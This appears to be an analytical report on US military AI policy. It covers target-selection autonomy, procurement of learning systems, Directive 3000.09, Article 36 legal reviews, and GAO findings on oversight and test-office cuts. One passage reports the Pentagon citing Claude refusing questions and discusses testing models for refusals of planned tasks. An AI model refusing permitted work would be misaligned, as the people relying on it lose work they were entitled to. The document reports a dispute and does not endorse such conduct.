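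The smaller search also depends less on old information. A commander who has just watched a road for an hour can predict fairly well what will be there in the next ten minutes, but much less well what will be there that afternoon. But the limits don't make the recogniser more accurate. If refugees arrive in a type of truck that it always mistakes for a launcher, even a short search could kill many of them.

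People who favour deciding in advance argue that approval during an attack is often nominal. Hawley supports much of this argument. He writes that officials have counted the mere presence of a person at the controls as human control, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He also accepts that a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because people checking each shot would be overwhelmed.

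Others want a person to decide at the moment of attack, at least on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped him. He still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean.

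His story shows that human judgement can fail even with good communications, but not that a machine would have judged better. Software given the same intercepts and sightings might have reached the same conclusion faster.

The Tornado case supports parts of both arguments. Most of the causes the British inquiry listed came from decisions made before the aircraft appeared on the radar, including the broad classification criteria, the missing IFF code, the return route and the crew's training. Better judgement at that stage could have prevented the shootdown without requiring anyone to think faster. But people made those earlier decisions too, and got them wrong. The crew were the last people who could have caught the error, and the inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have improved their chances. Setting limits before launch therefore doesn't remove the need for a supervisor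 during the mission when there is enough time and a good enough link for one to intervene.

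## Buying, fielding and updating learning systems

The contract for a drone's software, signed long before the drone is launched, determines whether the armed forces can test the model on images the supplier has never seen, retrain it when conditions change, and keep using it after a disagreement with the supplier. The Pentagon tried once before to replace specialised equipment with general-purpose hardware and changeable software, in a radio programme that cost billions of dollars and delivered much less than planned.

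### The Joint Tactical Radio System

The programme began in 1997. The Pentagon wanted one family of software-defined radios to replace 25 to 30 incompatible families, about 750,000 radios in all. Soldiers would add a waveform by loading a program from a library shared by all the new radios.

By 2012 the Pentagon had spent about $6 billion on the programme, according to a history Ars Technica published that year. The Pentagon had cut the planned library from more than 30 waveforms to nine. In October 2011 it had cancelled the Ground Mobile Radio, the main version for vehicles, because the radio was unlikely to meet the services' requirements at an affordable price. The forces did receive a handheld radio for riflemen, a backpack radio and a terminal for aircraft.

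The Army cut its planned purchase of vehicle radios from about 86,000 to about 10,000, which raised the price of each radio because development costs were spread over fewer units. Each $1 billion of development cost adds about $12,000 per radio across 86,000 radios, but $100,000 per radio across 10,000.

Changeable software helped less than the planners expected. The requirements grew from replacing old radios to relaying data across a whole mobile network, which took more processing power and produced more heat. Waveforms were also hard to move between radios. A common standard defined how the programs connected, but the most demanding signal processing ran on specialised chips, and engineers had to adapt that code for each kind of radio. The National Security Agency also had to certify the encryption, and a new waveform could mean new tests on every radio that ran it, so nine waveforms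 on five kinds of radio could mean testing 45 combinations.

### Old problems and new ones

Buyers of learning systems also struggle with requirements. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four US agencies, including Project Maven. Maven officials said that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements, to get it working quickly. They then found that they couldn't hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables. The vague requirements in Maven's early contracts left suppliers without a stable target, as the radio programme's excessive requirements did.

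Models are also hard to move between services. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the Army could copy a Navy model in minutes, but a model trained on sonar recordings would be useless to the Army without retraining on Army data. Courtney adds that the services label and store data differently, so engineers may have to reformat it before they can retrain or test a model.

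One service's approval of a learning system does not formally count in another. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start over, with no obligation to read the Air Force's results. Some new testing is justified because a turbine at sea produces different data, but the testers could at least reuse the Air Force's test methods.

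Learning systems also create new problems. A buyer can hire another company to rewrite a radio waveform from its specification, but may be unable to retrain a model if it has only the model's parameters, or weights, and not the original training data. The model may also drift, becoming less reliable as conditions change. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, told GAO that a model for assessing damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They expected it to make more errors on images from regions missing from its training data. They told the supplier about some of these limitations but did not document them for colleagues elsewhere.

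None of the four agencies GAO reviewed systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, and officials at all four said they had to work out for themselves how to buy it. They had trouble finding technical experts, securing data rights, contracting fast enough, defining requirements, testing models and predicting costs. GAO recommended that each agency require its staff to collect and share lessons, and all four agreed. GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

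### One model from requirement to retirement

Suppose the Army buys an image recogniser for an armoured vehicle, and the company builds it by training its own general image model further on Army images. The table shows one workable contract, not a standard one. Neither GAO nor Courtney describes a general rule on who pays for retesting, so the buyer and the company have to settle that in each contract.

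| Step | Who holds the data and weights | Who pays for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The Army holds its images, the company its general model | The Army, for small trials of rival models |
| Data | The company gets training images; the Army keeps the test images | The Army, for collecting and labelling test images |
| Contract | The company owns the weights and licenses them to the Army | The contract assigns the cost of later tests |
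| Acceptance test | The Army receives a copy of the weights | The Army for the first test, the company for a repeat after a failure |
| Authority to operate | The Army runs the accepted copy | The Army |
| Update | The company holds the new weights until the Army accepts them | The Army if it asked for the update, the company if it chose to change the model |
| Retirement | The Army archives the last version; the company deletes the Army's images | The Army, for testing the replacement |

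The requirement should state the acceptable error rates, the conditions in which they apply and how much worse an update may perform in any one of those conditions. Maven's officials now add such measures before awarding follow-on contracts. They also tried out several companies' models under small contracts before making larger purchases.

Keeping the test images secret prevents the company from training on them, deliberately or by accident. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems requires test data independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney. The White House budget office gives agencies similar advice in its April 2025 guidance on buying AI, but that guidance exempts national security systems, which include most weapons.

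Rights matter most when a model has to be changed. The Army can run a model with the weights alone, but it also needs the training images, their labels, the training code and permission to use them if a different company is to retrain the model properly. "Government purpose rights" should in principle let every part of the Pentagon use what the supplier delivers. Commercial licences, which the Pentagon often accepts because they are quicker, can limit use to one programme or group of users. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting on these questions with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training on them.

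Licensing software instead of owning it can also cost more. For the Army's planned XM-30 fighting vehicle, suppliers proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software. One proposal would have cost more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected it and is looking for cheaper licences.

After a model passes its acceptance test, an official must grant an authority to operate before it can enter service. In doing so, the official accepts the security risk of running the software on a given network. Courtney reports that getting this approval routinely takes three to six months or longer. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't cover a disconnected computer in the field, so the same model may need two assessments.

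A vague contract causes problems when the model is updated. Many agencies buy AI as a service, so the supplier provides the model and keeps changing it. The subscription may cover the cost of training each new version, but the Army still has to find out whether that version misses more vehicles in snow. One FEMA team used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that it couldn't require the supplier to test the model after the award.

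An investigator may need to rerun a retired model years later to find out why it labelled a bus as a launcher. That is impossible if the company has deleted its copy and the Army never received one. The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting signs of suicide risk in January 2023 because its benefits didn't justify the extra cost. The department didn't document the lessons, although it had several similar purchases under way.

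### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy, which Courtney summarises, sets up seven projects:

- Swarm Forge: find and expand new ways of fighting with AI.
- Agent Network: develop AI agents for battle management and decision support.
- Ender's Foundry: build AI-enabled simulations.
- Open Arsenal: turn technical intelligence into usable capabilities faster.
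- Project Grant: transform deterrence.
- GenAI.mil: give staff access to AI models at all classification levels.
- Enterprise Agents: use AI agents in office work.

The strategy also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office (now the Super Intelligence Office) to arrange for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". The deadline mainly affects commercial models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, because a recogniser that a company builds for one vehicle is never released publicly.

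The deadline conflicts with the time approval takes. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every month and each approval takes four months. If officials review versions in parallel, they always have about four reviews open, and the newest approved version is at least four months old. If they can review only one at a time, they approve three of the twelve versions released each year.

Hegseth's answer to delay is a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is a good argument for speed, since an old model may have known faults that its successor fixes. But waiving a test also forgoes the evidence it would have produced, and a newer model can be worse at a particular military task even if it is better on average.

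Courtney proposes matching the review to the risk. A chatbot that summarises documents would get an automated check within 72 hours. A model that supports intelligence analysis or maintenance would get a 15-day review that reuses another service's results. Targeting models and autonomous weapons would still go through the full process, with no fixed deadline. This fits the evidence better than one deadline for everything, although 15 days may be too short for an intelligence model whose output becomes a target list. The House Armed Services Committee has also proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme to report and track AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

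### Buying drones in large numbers

Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was an earlier attempt to buy quickly. Its goal was to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems by August 2025. News reports after the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. Even a complete delivery count would be weak evidence that the drones could work together or find their targets under jamming.

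The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over this work. Its budget was $225 million in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for 2027, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. That is more than 240 times as much. But The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* reports that the administration put the money in a separate budget bill that would be hard to pass. By December that bill appeared to have reached a dead end, according to a headline in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

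The Air Force, by contrast, buys its uncrewed combat aircraft separately from the software that plans and flies their missions. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first aircraft. A government-owned standard defines how the software connects to the aircraft, so the Air Force can replace one supplier's software with another's.

This should reduce dependence on a single company, but the Joint Tactical Radio System also had a common standard. A standard can ensure that a program runs on a second aircraft, but not that the program flies the aircraft well. A policy trained on one airframe would need new tests on another with different engines and handling. Funding is uncertain here too, because the House committee's bill would cut nearly $137 million from the programme's research budget.

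### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth wants to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). It would combine buying with operations, so that the people who use drones could work directly with engineers and get changes made quickly. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it.

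A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The team was to send guidance to the forces and instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. It was to consult Congress on the command's proposed buying powers by 31 December and put forward a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

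Creating the robotics command requires legislation, and support in Congress looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily. The idea has some backing in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would allow a similar command. Critics quoted in *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, a sceptical opinion article in Common Dreams, expect the new command to duplicate existing work. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the November memo.

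Mark Cancian of CSIS accepts the need for faster development but doubts that a combatant command should lead it, because such commands usually operate forces. He prefers an agency that develops systems and hands them to the services, as the Missile Defense Agency does. Operators who also buy systems can report a fault and test a correction within a week. But the same commander would then be responsible for fielding drones on time and for admitting that they don't work, which makes independent testing more important.

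### Faster approval for counter-drone equipment

Two days before announcing the command, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of equipment that detects or stops drones. This equipment often includes trained models that classify radio signals or images. ExecutiveGov reports that officials must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. They must also use test results and approvals from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat.

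An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. A request unanswered for 30 days goes to the defense secretary's office. Legal reviews of weapons should take about ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. According to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November changes who coordinates those reviews and tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

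Treating delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without a working jammer is exposed while officials deliberate. Reusing test results also saves money when the equipment and conditions are the same. But a detector whose alarms are mostly true near a front line may raise mostly false alarms at an airport. A time-limited approval can reduce this risk if someone counts the false alarms before renewing it.

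The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Neither the press release nor ExecutiveGov's account specifies whether retraining a model counts as a material change. This matters because an update can alter which signals a jammer attacks without changing any visible part of it.

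The memo also supports Project Spectrum Strike, in which the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, aims to automate the approval of requests to use radio frequencies. *Project Spectrum Strike*, DIU's June 2026 call for bids, says that approval takes 75 to 180 days, with staff passing paperwork between disconnected databases. DIU wants AI agents to read the forms, apply the rules and approve routine requests in less than five days, with people on the loop. A physical model of how signals travel would predict interference, and the agents would pass risky requests to a person. DIU offered $2 million in prizes and planned the final demonstrations for August, using simulated data for an armoured brigade.

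One requirement is that the software never miss a request that could interfere with flight safety or satellite navigation. No test can prove that the miss rate is exactly zero, just as failure-free trials of a drone cannot prove that it will never fail. The software could reach zero by sending every request to a person, but that would bring back the delay. The buyer therefore has to set a tolerable miss rate and measure how many harmless requests people still have to review.

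### Conditions set by suppliers

The January strategy also calls for "any lawful use" wording in future AI contracts, so that suppliers add no limits beyond those in law. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, objected to their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. After months of negotiation failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

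The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a military system fail when lives depend on it. Commanders can't easily plan an operation around software if its supplier may object. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes two incidents that the Pentagon cited as evidence. In one, researchers at a government agency asked Claude questions that it would not answer. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible operation would breach its terms of use.

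Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company also argues that the government punished it for its views. A supplier's views on reliability deserve some weight because it may know of weaknesses in its model that the buyer hasn't found. If companies expect to be excluded for insisting on limits, they may become less willing to discuss those weaknesses.

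The courts have split on the designation. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck it down under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe explains that the first law requires a bad motive, while the appeals court held that the second does not. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not a US company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

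In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless a court changes the September ruling, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

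The appeals court decided only that Hegseth's concern was reasonable, not that Claude would fail in an operation. A few refusals show that a model can refuse, but not how often it would refuse a planned task. Testers could measure that by running the task many times on the exact version the forces will use. The supplier can change or withdraw a model it runs as a service, but it can't change the behaviour of a frozen copy that the Pentagon holds on its own computers.

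A presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses part of this concern by barring vendors from disabling models that the government has already deployed. The ban does not stop a model from refusing tasks because of its training, so the buyer has to test for refusals before accepting the model and again after each update.

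## Policy, legal review and independent oversight

Anthropic tried to limit military use of its models by contract, but limits that apply regardless of who supplies the software come from government policy and the law of war. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them or require a person to approve every shot, contrary to some news reports. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

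### Who selects the target

The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects either individual targets or "specific target groups".

A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone against a column seen on video has therefore selected its targets. If the operator instead tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model within five kilometres, the operator has not selected the targets, and the drone is an autonomous weapon.

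Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on what its designers intended. If a drone loses the truck its pilot chose and locks on to a similar one by mistake, the engagement is unintended, but the drone is still semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if its designers meant it to find a substitute. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs review as an autonomous weapon, even if crews rarely use the autonomous mode.

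### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. The US government told other states in 2018 that the wording is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A commander might exercise that judgement by approving each shot, or by choosing where and when to launch.

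A firmer rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A drone whose link is jammed can't get that input, so it has to break off once it can no longer stay within those limits.

### What testers must show

The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them and whether or not the operational test office oversees the programme. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, which makes faults easier to correct.

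The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon minimises failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Showing that a weapon's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about ten times as many failure-free missions as showing that it is below 1%.

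### Two drones under the directive

Suppose the Army wants two attack drones with the same airframe, camera and target recognition system. A pilot picks the first drone's target, and the drone follows it after the communications link fails. The second drone searches an area and picks its own target.

| Stage | Pilot picks the target | Drone picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
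| Before formal development | Ordinary approval, with a record of why the drone needs no senior review | Approval by the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Testing | Realistic developmental and operational tests | The same, with senior officials checking the results |
| Legal review | Required | Required, with a preliminary review before development |
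| Before fielding | Ordinary approval, with an updated record | Approval by the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

Before development, the three officials check, among other things, that the second drone's way of selecting targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that trained operators can understand its controls and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. The officials all work for the Pentagon. The operational test office belongs to the working group that advises them but does not vote on the approval.

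Some autonomous weapons don't need senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. Another covers similar defence of uncrewed vehicles. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the main exemption when defending a base. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still be tested under a separate requirement.

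### When the model changes after approval

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". If officials approved the second drone for attacking launchers in the desert, retraining it to attack fuel trucks in snow would clearly require a new review, but retraining it on more pictures of the same launchers in the same desert probably would not.

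A programme therefore has a reason to ask for a broad first approval. An approval for "military vehicles in all weather", for example, would cover most later updates.

The threshold for new tests is lower, since any change after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate tests to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers also have to look for new "operating states", a concept that suits conventional software better than trained models. A drone's states might be searching, tracking and attacking, with a table listing the permitted moves between them. Retraining the object recogniser can alter which objects move the drone from searching to attacking, but testers who looked only for new states would miss this because the table stays the same.

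The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that keeps learning in use. On a strict reading, every adjustment to the model is a change that needs testing, which would in practice prevent an armed drone's targeting from adapting in the field. On a looser reading, officials could approve the learning process once and treat later adjustments as part of it, but they would then be approving behaviour that no tester has observed.

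### Radios, jammers and planning tools

The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or cyber tools. A radio that learns which channel to use is not a weapon, so by itself it isn't covered either. But if the radio carries video and abort orders for an armed drone, testing the drone properly includes testing the radio, because the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

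It is less clear how the directive applies to jammers. The directive covers non-kinetic force, which works by means other than physical impact, but only when a weapon system applies it. If the Pentagon classes an autonomous jammer as a weapon system, the jammer needs testing and legal review, but it is exempt from senior review as long as it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemption depends on what the jammer attacks, even if the jamming also affects others. For example, a jammer that learns to stop drones by blocking satellite navigation could also block it for an ambulance helicopter.

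Software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System and the Agent Network, is probably outside the directive as well, because it is not a weapon. Such software can influence thousands of strikes without the senior review that a new type of autonomous drone would need.

### The April doctrine and the June order

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it or announce the change. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and, in a story carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. In that chapter, the Pentagon foresees a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

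This is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The directive already permits weapons that act under supervision, so the move breaks no existing rule. But under the directive, most such weapons outside defensive roles need special approval, while the doctrine presents them as the likely future of targeting in general. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames.

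Responding to concerns about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This describes present practice, but the directive doesn't require a person in the loop. The official did not say which decisions are critical.

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A national security memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy. It may have finished a revision without releasing it, as happened with the doctrine, although US law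 requires it to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

### The dispute over human control

Campaigners want to require "meaningful human control", which they consider stronger than appropriate judgement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and described them as "morally repugnant". Critics argue that weapons under little human control could behave unpredictably, kill soldiers and civilians, and cause wars to escalate quickly.

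The doctrine's main counterargument is speed. This argument is strongest for missile defence, but the directive already exempts much of that work from senior review. It is weaker for a drone looking for parked trucks, unless jamming has cut the drone's communications link.

Some criticism of the directive concerns its definitions rather than ethics. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap, and favours updating the definitions over replacing them. A revision that reclassified a drone from autonomous to semi-autonomous would remove the senior review without making the drone's recogniser more accurate.

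### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 extends this requirement to the acquisition or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

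A reviewer begins with the weapon's design and intended use, then checks whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and chemical weapons. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. A weapon that passes this review can still be used unlawfully, so a commander has to judge whether a particular target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

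The answers rarely change after the review of a shell, but for a learning system they may depend on the model. If a drone's recogniser mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher, and a brigade's drones observe 500 civilian trucks a day, they will make about one such mistake every two days. If an update raised the error rate to one in 50, they would make ten a day. The drone and its warhead would look the same to the reviewer, but there would be much weaker evidence that its users can direct it at military targets.

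The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed review. The guide predates today's trained models and doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a modification. If each review took ten working days, reviewing every version of a drone updated monthly would take 120 working days a year.

A review could instead approve a range of performance. The lawyers might accept any version that stays below a set error rate for each type of civilian vehicle, in stated surroundings and against stated targets. Any version outside those limits would need a new review. This works for frozen models. If the model adapts in the field, the lawyers would also need evidence that a separate mechanism keeps it within the limits between tests.

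As worded, the directive requires legal review of a "modification" but a new senior review only when a change is substantial. An update could therefore need a lawyer's approval without going back to the three senior officials.

Article 36 has important gaps. A state reviews its own weapons, and it doesn't have to publish the results or explain its method. Lawyers also disagree on whether software that recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons counts as a "means or method of warfare" that needs review.

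### The responsible-AI tenets

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, provides a check from outside the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 it added six tenets for putting them into practice, covering governance, users' trust, the life of a product from purchase to retirement, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce.

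A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks. Twenty-nine were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

GAO asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, out of 378 that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. The projects included target recognition and AI agents. A majority of the organisations reported at least first steps towards applying the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The less favourable answers appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story:

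- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

A team that looks for risks is more likely to find some, so the six projects are not necessarily the worst. The other four may have safer systems or have looked less carefully. The four answers on requirements are more worrying, since testers usually check a system against its requirements. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports these answers more strongly, as meaning that none of those projects' requirements matched the tenets. Some projects were at an early stage, which may also explain part of the uncertainty about monitoring.

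Ten projects are too few to establish a rate for all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The survey also recorded what officials said and did not test any system.

The tenets have little force of their own. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction. The Pentagon has also changed what "responsible AI" covers. Under its January 2026 strategy, the term includes using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

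The Responsible AI Division, which promotes the tenets, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division's parent office used to report to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering, who therefore oversees both the development of new technology and the staff who promote its responsible use.

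A council where Pentagon organisations discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they ran into during that time.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had made neither change by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had complained in January of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The council had stopped meeting for most of a year, so it can't have slowed the projects during that period. Three Democratic senators wrote to the Pentagon in September that some agencies may have put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

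### Cuts to the operational test office

The operational test office has a stronger position than the Responsible AI Division because it was created by US law and can report to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, keep only one senior executive and end contractor support within seven days, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article on GAO's review of the cuts. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. A government-wide pause in November stopped the layoffs, and staffing later partly recovered.

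The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to Legis1, a website that summarised the same GAO report of 30 June 2026. That is about 1.4 programmes for each of the 126 posts, but almost 6 for each of 30. The workload per person was probably in between after the partial recovery, although the loss of contractors, which these ratios leave out, would make it heavier.

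GAO found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee operational and live-fire tests. Staff feared that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unresolved limitations, especially under a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. These warnings do not show how many weapons are faulty. A fault that a cancelled test would have revealed may go undetected until the weapon fails in use.

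Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and promised better "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts to be cut, so most of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending. Congress created a separate test office because the armed services' own operational test agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, although a central office that duplicates those agencies' work can delay a weapon without making it safer.

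Testing may become even less independent. The Senate's bill for a robotics command would give the command operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so the command could test the drones it uses.

### Britain, NATO and China

British policy covers AI in general rather than one category of weapon, so it applies to a learning radio or a planning tool that the US directive would leave out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes five ethical principles from 2022 and a more detailed policy from 2024, Joint Service Publication 936, which applies across defence. The ministry has also had an ethics panel since 2021 to advise on its policies and challenge them.

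The UK government has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon. This avoids arguments over whether a particular drone counts as one, but it also means that Britain has no direct equivalent of the senior review that the US definition triggers. Britain must still comply with Article 36 because it has ratified Additional Protocol I.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The governability principle is close to the Pentagon's and includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help members apply the principles, but each member still approves its own weapons.

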